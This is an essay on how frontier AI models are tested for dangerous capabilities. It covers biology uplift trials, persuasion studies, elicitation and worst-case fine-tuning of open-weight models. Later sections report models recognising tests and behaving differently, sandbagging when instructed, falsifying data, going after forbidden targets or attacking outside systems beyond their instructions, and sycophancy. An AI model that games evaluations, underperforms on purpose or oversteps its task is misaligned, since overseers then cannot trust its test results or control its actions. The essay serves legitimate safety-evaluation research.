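In an uplift trial, experimenters give a model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. By contrast, OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement include no researchers for the model to help, and written biology tests include no novices.

### The logic of a trial

Researchers assign people to the two groups at random. If volunteers chose their own group, the most determined might all pick the model, and researchers could not tell whether the model or the determination had produced the better results. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly if the groups are large enough.

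The comparison group gets whatever an attacker without the model would have, usually the open internet. Without that group, researchers could credit the model with information anyone can find with a search engine. The task has to be a safe stand-in for the dangerous one, such as making a harmless virus instead of a pathogen. Where possible, graders don't know which group produced the results, because a grader who expects the model to help may mark its users more generously.

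Researchers can report uplift as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose a model raises the success rate on an easy task from 40% to 60%, and on a hard task from 1% to 3%. The difference is larger for the easy task (20 percentage points against 2), but the ratio is larger for the hard one (3 against 1.5). If 1,000 people tried each task, the model would add 200 successes on the easy task and only 20 on the hard one. The difference is therefore the better guide to added harm, and Google's misuse thresholds refer to added harm.

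### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of this kind, with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Students given GPT-4 used the standard version, while experts used one that did not refuse dangerous questions.

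OpenAI divided a biological attack into five stages, and participants wrote answers to one research task for each stage. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each one on a different biological agent so that nobody could assemble the answers into a plan. A virologist who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they included all the key steps), completeness (whether they included the necessary detail) and innovation (whether they offered a new approach). A second expert checked the scores. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

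Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. The students' gains were only 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty.

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. This standard correction holds each test to a stricter threshold, because a researcher who runs 20 tests of a useless drug can expect about one to look like a success by luck. However, OpenAI noted that if it had tested only total accuracy, it would have needed no correction and the result would have been significant. It also pointed out that these statistical conventions guard against false alarms, but that missing a real danger is the more serious mistake in a safety test.

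OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this might overstate the results. "At most" is too strong, because the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. It had about 25 people in each group and, as OpenAI acknowledged, could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI listed other weaknesses. The students were more educated and experienced than it had intended, and those with GPT-4 spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The model had no web browsing or other tools. The completeness scores may also reflect GPT-4's tendency to write long answers, since people who use a search engine don't always write down every detail they find.

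The trial also tested only written plans, which cannot measure laboratory access or skill. OpenAI inferred that one of these, rather than access to information, was more likely to be the main obstacle to bioterrorism, because participants found step-by-step material online more easily than it expected, yet bioterrorism is rare.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical laboratory work by 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. Participants came to a laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,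 without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks formed the core sequence, which represents the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

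Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). These counts are too small to show that the models were no help.

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the comparison group and 40% of the model group to succeed, or roughly 14 people and 31. The trial would probably have detected a gap that large. Only five people in the comparison group and four in the model group succeeded, so few that three more successes in the model group would have raised its rate to 9.1%, and the ratio of its rate to the comparison group's from 0.79 to 1.38.

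A difference of three people could easily be due to chance. If the models really doubled the success rate, from 5% to 10%, the model group would still have no more successes than the comparison group in about one in seven trials of this size. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates in the actual trial runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

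The results for individual tasks are more informative, because more people completed some of them. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the model group had a higher completion rate on all but the final step of DNA assembly.

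After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical analysis. The analysis treats the effects on different tasks as related, so the fairly strong evidence on cell culture also influences the estimate for virus production, where few people succeeded. The estimated success rate for a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with models as without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, it was 1.32 times as high (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

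The estimated ratio for the core sequence rose from 0.79 to 1.32 with no additional successes, because the analysis used other results as well. Some pooling of this kind is reasonable, but the participants' transcripts suggest caution. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for DNA assembly. If models help with one kind of work and mislead people in another, pooling the results makes the models look more helpful in the second than they were. The evidence supports modest help with some laboratory skills, but the effect on the whole sequence is still uncertain.

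This result contrasts with the models' performance on exams, where OpenAI's o3, one of the models on offer, had already outscored most expert virologists on questions about failed experiments. One reason may be that laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may also not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. However, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so lack of use is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

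Hong and colleagues warned against treating their estimate as a worst case, because models improve and people get better at using them. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

### When the person is the target

The biology trials measure how much a model helps its user, but the concern with manipulation is how a model affects the person it talks to. The "Make-me-say" game tested whether a model could get someone to say a particular word. Newer trials measure changes in what people believe and do.

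*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, unlike persuasion by facts and sound arguments. The Google DeepMind team ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal investment and health supplements.

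Participants first recorded their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side, and the rest discussed the topic with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques in half of these conversations, and not to deceive anyone or make up facts in the other half. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The charities, investment funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

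Gemini was most effective on investment, where both versions changed more opinions than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, both versions strengthened opinions and made people more willing to sign a petition. Results on health were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards. This may be because the health cards claimed to contain reviews from other users, which could have made them unusually convincing, and a model looks less dangerous when the comparison group sees more convincing material.

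The researchers also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. In the policy conversations, another AI model found at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet this large difference often had no significant effect on what participants believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion. These appeals may have backfired, or Gemini may have used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, a developer can't estimate a model's influence by counting its manipulative remarks.

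Results from one country were also a poor guide to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Google DeepMind uses studies like these to judge whether a model has reached the company's Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective than the non-AI comparison but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it was below the alert threshold. The comparison with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were safe.

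These outcomes, such as giving up part of a three-dollar bonus, are also far from the severe harm that the CCL concerns, and no ethical trial could come much closer. The trial counts every change of opinion, including those that Gemini brought about with good arguments, so it measures persuasion more directly than manipulation.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A set of cards is a weak comparison for AI. A campaign that didn't use AI would send people to talk to voters, so it is more useful to test whether AI is more persuasive than they are. The UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported the experiments in June in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

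In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI model, and then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed opinions relative to that group.

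| Persuader | Preparation | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, on issues they chose | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
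| AI models | Instructions to rely on information | 13.9 (first two experiments) |

The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even though most of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. It remained more persuasive after debaters received coaching in which they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect higher than the AI average.

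The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely tracked how persuasive each group was. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Participants were bad at spotting false claims, which were associated with about as much opinion change as accurate ones.

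This helps explain the result but makes it only slightly less worrying, because someone using AI to sway an election would have no reason to slow it down to human speed. However, the set-up may have exaggerated the AI's lead, because the human debaters, unlike human campaigners, could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the other person had replied.

The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly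 have been between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

Most of the influence had faded when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment got another £1 to divide, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

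### The disagreement over persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later. The companies disagree more about whether a framework for catastrophic risks should cover AI's influence on people than about whether AI can influence them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, did not specify which of the company's five criteria persuasion failed to meet. It was most likely the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because propaganda usually works gradually and opponents can answer it. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

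Google DeepMind worries that somebody could misuse a highly manipulative model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, with severe results. The Gemini 3 Pro report lists economic, physical and psychological harm as well as damage to democracy, and Akbulut and colleagues add that small harms to individuals could become large ones across a society. Google DeepMind accepts that research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage, so it called its threshold exploratory, whereas OpenAI left persuasion out altogether. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering persuasiveness, which is close to what the trials measure.

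Critics of OpenAI's decision, including thezvi, did not accept that persuasion falls outside the criteria. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up gives OpenAI some support, because people mostly drifted back to their earlier opinions. But someone who is persuaded only temporarily can still do something that is hard to reverse, such as casting a vote or giving a stranger a password that is then used in a break-in. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that a misaligned AI system could persuade its auditors. It would need to influence only a few people for a short time.

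OpenAI's case is stronger on its criterion of severity. The largest effects were measured in paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes reading messages from a stranger, and it is hard to get millions of voters to do that. None of these trials shows how a shift of 14 points would lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The evidence so far justifies tracking the ability, but not claiming that any current model is close to causing harm on that scale.

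Whether a company has a threshold is also a poor guide to how its models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful positions, such as joining an extremist movement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models almost always refused on the most extreme topics. Google had added the threshold, but its Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Google's framework allows this because it requires safeguards against misuse only once a model reaches the threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

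### What the method costs in time

Trials with people take months, and developers release new models in the meantime. Participants in Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, because OpenAI hadn't released it before then. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro to replace the Gemini models used in the trial.

Google DeepMind faced this delay when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so it drew on preliminary results from a laboratory trial of Gemini 2.5 Pro with novices. This was probably Hong and colleagues' trial, which had the same funder and tested the same generation of Gemini. Google DeepMind called the results a useful signal, but they are more useful if the older model helped novices a lot, because a stronger successor probably will too. If the older model gave little help, the successor might still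 give a lot.

A trial is also hard to finish before a model's release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra only about three weeks before its release. An eight-week laboratory trial started that day would have ended about five weeks after the release, with the data still to be analysed. Hackenburg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by switching to newer models as their experiments went on, but they still had to wait months to find out how long the effects lasted.

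Researchers could save time and money by reusing the results of an old comparison group and recruiting people only to use the new model. But people would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in recruitment or laboratory conditions could be mistaken for uplift. A comparison group without AI is also becoming artificial, because ordinary internet use now includes AI. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI summaries that search engines show.

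Another option is to run occasional trials to learn how scores on the quicker tests relate to people's success. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scores well above o3, one of the models in the novice trial, on the Virology Capabilities Test, but one trial isn't enough to tell whether a higher score would make a novice much more likely to succeed. Researchers would need to run larger trials than Hong and colleagues did, on several models with different scores. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.

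## Why a test can understate what a model can do

In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, about 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image to one, so they may have got less help than the models could give. Testers can also miss some of what a model can do. A score shows what the model did with one team's prompts, tools and time, and another team might get more out of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do. It says that better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out abilities that neither OpenAI nor its outside testers saw.

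Understating what a model can do is mainly a problem when the score is low. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it failed a test has to show that a determined attacker would not have done much better with it. Suppose testers try three set-ups on a hacking test and score 41%, 48% and 52%. They should report 52% rather than the average, because an attacker would use the best set-up. The attacker might also find a fourth that scores 65%.

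### What testers can change

Elicitation covers everything testers do to close that gap. The main levers differ in who else could pull them.

| Lever | What testers change | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | How they word the task, and which instructions and examples they add | Any user |
| Tools | Whether the model can search the web, run code or use specialist software | Users with some technical skill |
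| Scaffold | How the surrounding software keeps notes, divides up work and handles mistakes | Users with more skill and time |
| Computing per attempt | How long the model can reason, and how many tries it gets | Anyone who can pay |
| Refusals | Whether the model turns down dangerous requests | Anyone who finds a way round them or has the weights |
| Further training | What the model has practised | Anyone with the weights, and customers whom the developer lets fine-tune it |

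Changing only the scaffold can greatly raise a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and it does not test for dangerous capabilities. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on the same day in September 2026. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model works from during a long task.

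The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies. The higher score would be more relevant for judging danger, since attackers have no reason to use the same scaffold as everyone else. Testers shouldn't expect a 37-point gain on every test, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a fuller set of controls for their hacking puzzles, one model improved slightly and another got worse.

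Companies already know how to search for a higher score. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best result. Stanford University researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that this is quick to do and helps with marketing. They also complained that OpenAI did not always explain its tests properly in the Astra card. For example, it did not give the number of questions in one internal test of how often the model makes things up.

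The same persistence would be good practice on a danger test. But the incentive is reversed, because a company whose model scores high may have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. Outsiders therefore need to know how hard a developer tried on each test, which they can't learn from the score alone.

### Testing without refusals

A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on them even if it could answer them. Testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. This gives a better idea of what an attacker could get from the model after bypassing the refusals or stealing the weights.

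GPT-6 Astra's results show how much uncertainty refusals can add. On the 60 biorisk questions written with Gryphon Scientific, it scored 63.3%, or 90.0% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. If the model had answered every question, its score would have fallen within that 27-point range, which includes the 80% indicative threshold. The range was under seven points for GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights but refuses less, and a version that never refused would have had a single score.

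Even then, the score would be a lower bound, because the testers might not have found the best prompts or tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that most AI risk evaluations are biased towards underestimating the worst case, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst possible. Using helpful-only models, tools and small changes to a model's weights reduces this bias, but they judge that no established method can estimate the worst case with high confidence.

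Their example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, which made the model so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed this. The example supports their conclusion but has a different cause, because the behaviour appeared in ordinary use, without elicitation. More elicitation would not have helped if the tests did not measure excessive agreement.

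### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o problem by going back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, copy and modify. OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. By the time Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people were downloading the larger one more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

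Open weights also let attackers use every method in the table, including further training. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that a determined attacker would modify the model. So before release they trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

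OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a good deal of extra training on it. OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing, then made two versions, one as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser, and the other as capable as possible in hacking. It left out AI self-improvement because it thought the model was far from the High threshold and that modest extra training would not change this.

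The comparison models were OpenAI's closed o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The team used o3 as a reference point below OpenAI's High threshold. It used the open models to help estimate marginal risk, which is the danger gpt-oss would add beyond that of models attackers could already download.

The training made a clear difference in biology. On one set of written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than a helpful-only o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others, and its average on SecureBio's tests was about the same as o3's. Among open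 models, it was usually the most capable or close to it, though often by a small margin.

The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level puzzles stayed below o3's, and its slight rise could have been due to chance. No model got through any of the practice networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its score, and web browsing helped with only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. That might be practical for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws, but an intruder who made hundreds of attempts on a live network would risk discovery.

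The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available to attackers but did not substantially advance them. The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

### How far the gpt-oss result goes

The study is much stronger evidence than a refusal rate, because the people who tried to make the model dangerous had OpenAI's best training methods and knew the model well. They also tried several other ways of raising the hacking score, none of which added more than four points. When extra effort adds little to the score, testers have some reason to think they are near the model's limit.

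However, these results are near the limit only of the methods the team tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data was small and lacked examples of real unknown flaws, and that their scaffolds were simple. They had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the original training data, and an attacker might gain something by putting it back. But o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without the same filtering, did about equally well in biology after the same treatment, which is some evidence against this. A test before release also can't include methods invented later, which people could use on weights they have already downloaded.

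The comparison with other open models errs on the side of caution. The team gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could get from DeepSeek or Kimi, and therefore overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

A more serious problem is that marginal risk has no fixed baseline. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that a series of open releases could reach the High threshold in small steps, and said that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. According to Bengio and colleagues, open models now trail closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, and several developers of closed models can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss remained below o3, but that argument would not apply to an open model that reached the level of those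 closed models.

Casper and colleagues criticised the field more than this study. As far as they knew, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. There was no standard procedure, so results from different groups were hard to compare. Researchers had also concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can alter a model in other ways, such as by merging it with another. Casper and colleagues warned that without common tests, developers could miss dangerous abilities and might be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well on whichever test they choose.

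### Models that recognise a test

Even with thorough elicitation, a test can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. OpenAI also studies a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it.

Developers mostly measure both from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. A second AI model searches this text for signs that the first suspects a test. The table gives the evaluation awareness results from the GPT-6 Astra card. Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI systems, ran the first set of tests. In the simulation, OpenAI had models continue real tasks its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent.

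| Setting | Model | Runs with written signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| | GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The original coding work | A mixture of models | 0.76% |

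Test awareness seems to depend heavily on how artificial the situation looks. It was also more common in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier models, and OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of it. Thezvi expects future Astra models to be aware of tests all the time unless OpenAI changes course. An increase from one model to the next isn't enough to establish that, but awareness is clearly rising.

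These figures are also hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues. A falling rate could therefore mean that a model suspects a test less often or that it has stopped mentioning its suspicions. The figures could also overstate how much suspicion affects behaviour, since a model might briefly wonder whether it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway.

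### Recognising a test and failing it on purpose

There is good evidence that models recognise some tests, but much weaker evidence that they deliberately do badly on capability tests. To do so, a model would have to recognise the test, have some reason to score low, be able to underperform on purpose, and do it without being asked.

OpenAI has tested whether its models can deliberately underperform. When it told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do so on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch GPT-6 Astra reliably if the model did this covertly. That is worrying, but the models were following an instruction, so the experiment did not measure how often a model would underperform on its own initiative.

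The flat biology scores that made thezvi suspect GPT-6.2 Astra of holding back also can't show whether it did. Further training offers a better check. If a model has the knowledge but withholds it, rewarding correct answers on some questions should quickly raise its score on others. If it lacks the knowledge, the improvement should be slower and smaller. Training gpt-oss directly on hacking barely changed its score, so by this standard it showed little sign of holding back in that area. The check is expensive, though, and it is inconclusive if the training also gives the model new knowledge.

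### Why alignment tests suffer more

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a capability result only if the model also deliberately underperforms. Recognition alone can spoil an alignment test, because the test is meant to find out what the model would do in real use. Similarly, a chemistry exam still measures chemistry when students know they are being examined, but a test of their honesty may not work if they know somebody is watching.

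A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs. The usual 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is then about 0.3%, because a higher rate would probably have shown up at least once. But if the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the runs in which it didn't recognise the test provide evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

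| Runs in which the model recognises the test | Runs that still count | Highest plausible rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 500 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 50 | 5.8% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |

If the model recognised tests only as often as models wrote that they did in Apollo's tests, the loss would be modest. It would be severe only if the model also recognised most of the remaining tests without writing that it did, and nobody knows how often that happens.

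In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo thought that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model was often aware of being tested and the testing period was short.

A dispute over another OpenAI test shows how hard it is to tell whether a model's recognition that it is being tested has affected the result. OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark, and planted an easier flag on a system outside the assigned task. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to take the forbidden flag in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI featured this kind of result on the newer model's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

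*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the situation was contrived and probably easy to recognise, noting that in at least half of the runs Astra had reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI later revised the card to distinguish such reasoning from cases where it seemed to affect what the model did. According to the revised card, Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered the planted flag. Sol therefore showed more suspicion of the trap in its written reasoning, yet it attacked far more often. This counts against the simple explanation that Astra behaved well because it had spotted the trap, though Astra might have spotted it without writing so.

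Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly noticed mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. But the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly called real surroundings simulated before acting outside their instructions, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation offers little protection to real systems.

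### What developers propose

One response is to make tests look more like ordinary work. For the simulation in the table, OpenAI took 54,218 past Codex tasks, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write that step. Another AI model simulated the computer's replies. When a judge model was shown a real and a simulated version and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. If the imitation were perfect, it would do so 50% of the time.

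Astra received 34 flags for seriously misaligned behaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had written about being tested, the reduction was 57%, so written awareness of testing doesn't explain the improvement. Astra could still have done better because it recognised tests without writing about them. It mentioned tests in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, nearly 13 times the rate in the original work, but OpenAI gives this gap less weight because the original work came from a mixture of models.

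OpenAI also built some alignment tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have practised on them. It suggests treating a test in which the model reasons about how it is graded much like a test whose answers it saw in training. Bengio and colleagues suggest removing cues that show a model it is being tested, designing tests that are harder to game, and monitoring models for suspicious behaviour during tests. None of these methods would reveal a model that recognised a test without showing it. The Singapore report therefore treats evaluation awareness as an open research problem.

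The behaviour that matters most is the hardest to test realistically. OpenAI can replay thousands of ordinary coding tasks, but few of them give a model a chance to do catastrophic harm. Testers usually have to invent such a chance to see what the model would do, and the model can more easily recognise an invented one as a test.

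## What a test score does and does not show about danger

Evaluation awareness is one of several reasons a test result can mislead. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues listed six limitations of model evaluation, and later work offers some evidence on each.

### The 2023 list and what happened since

Some of the danger depends on things outside the model. A model might later use newer models as tools, or society might cope less well with powerful AI than people expected. The target's defences also matter. The software in Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, had no security updates from September 2026 or later, according to Help Net Security. The same model might therefore do worse against a company that keeps its software current and better against one that has updated nothing for years. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)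 adds that developers often assess a model early, while many harms emerge only after other companies have built it into their products.

Shevlane and colleagues also warned that nobody can foresee every path to harm. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. Google has a separate threshold for almost exactly that possibility, so it was not obscure, and developers have probably overlooked less obvious paths too.

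Other abilities exist but are hard to uncover. GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a more extreme example. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

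The evidence on whether abilities emerge suddenly is mixed. Shevlane and colleagues worried that some abilities appear only in larger models, which would make tests on smaller ones a poor guide. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed, which looks like a sudden gain. But Irregular found a much smaller gap between the same two models. Much of the apparent jump may therefore come from scoring a long attack as pass or fail, though a company that relied on that score would still have had no warning.

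The testing ecosystem has grown, but Bengio and colleagues consider it still immature. Outside reviews like METR's are an improvement on 2023, though the Indian newspaper Business Standard noted in November 2026 that developers still do much of the testing themselves.

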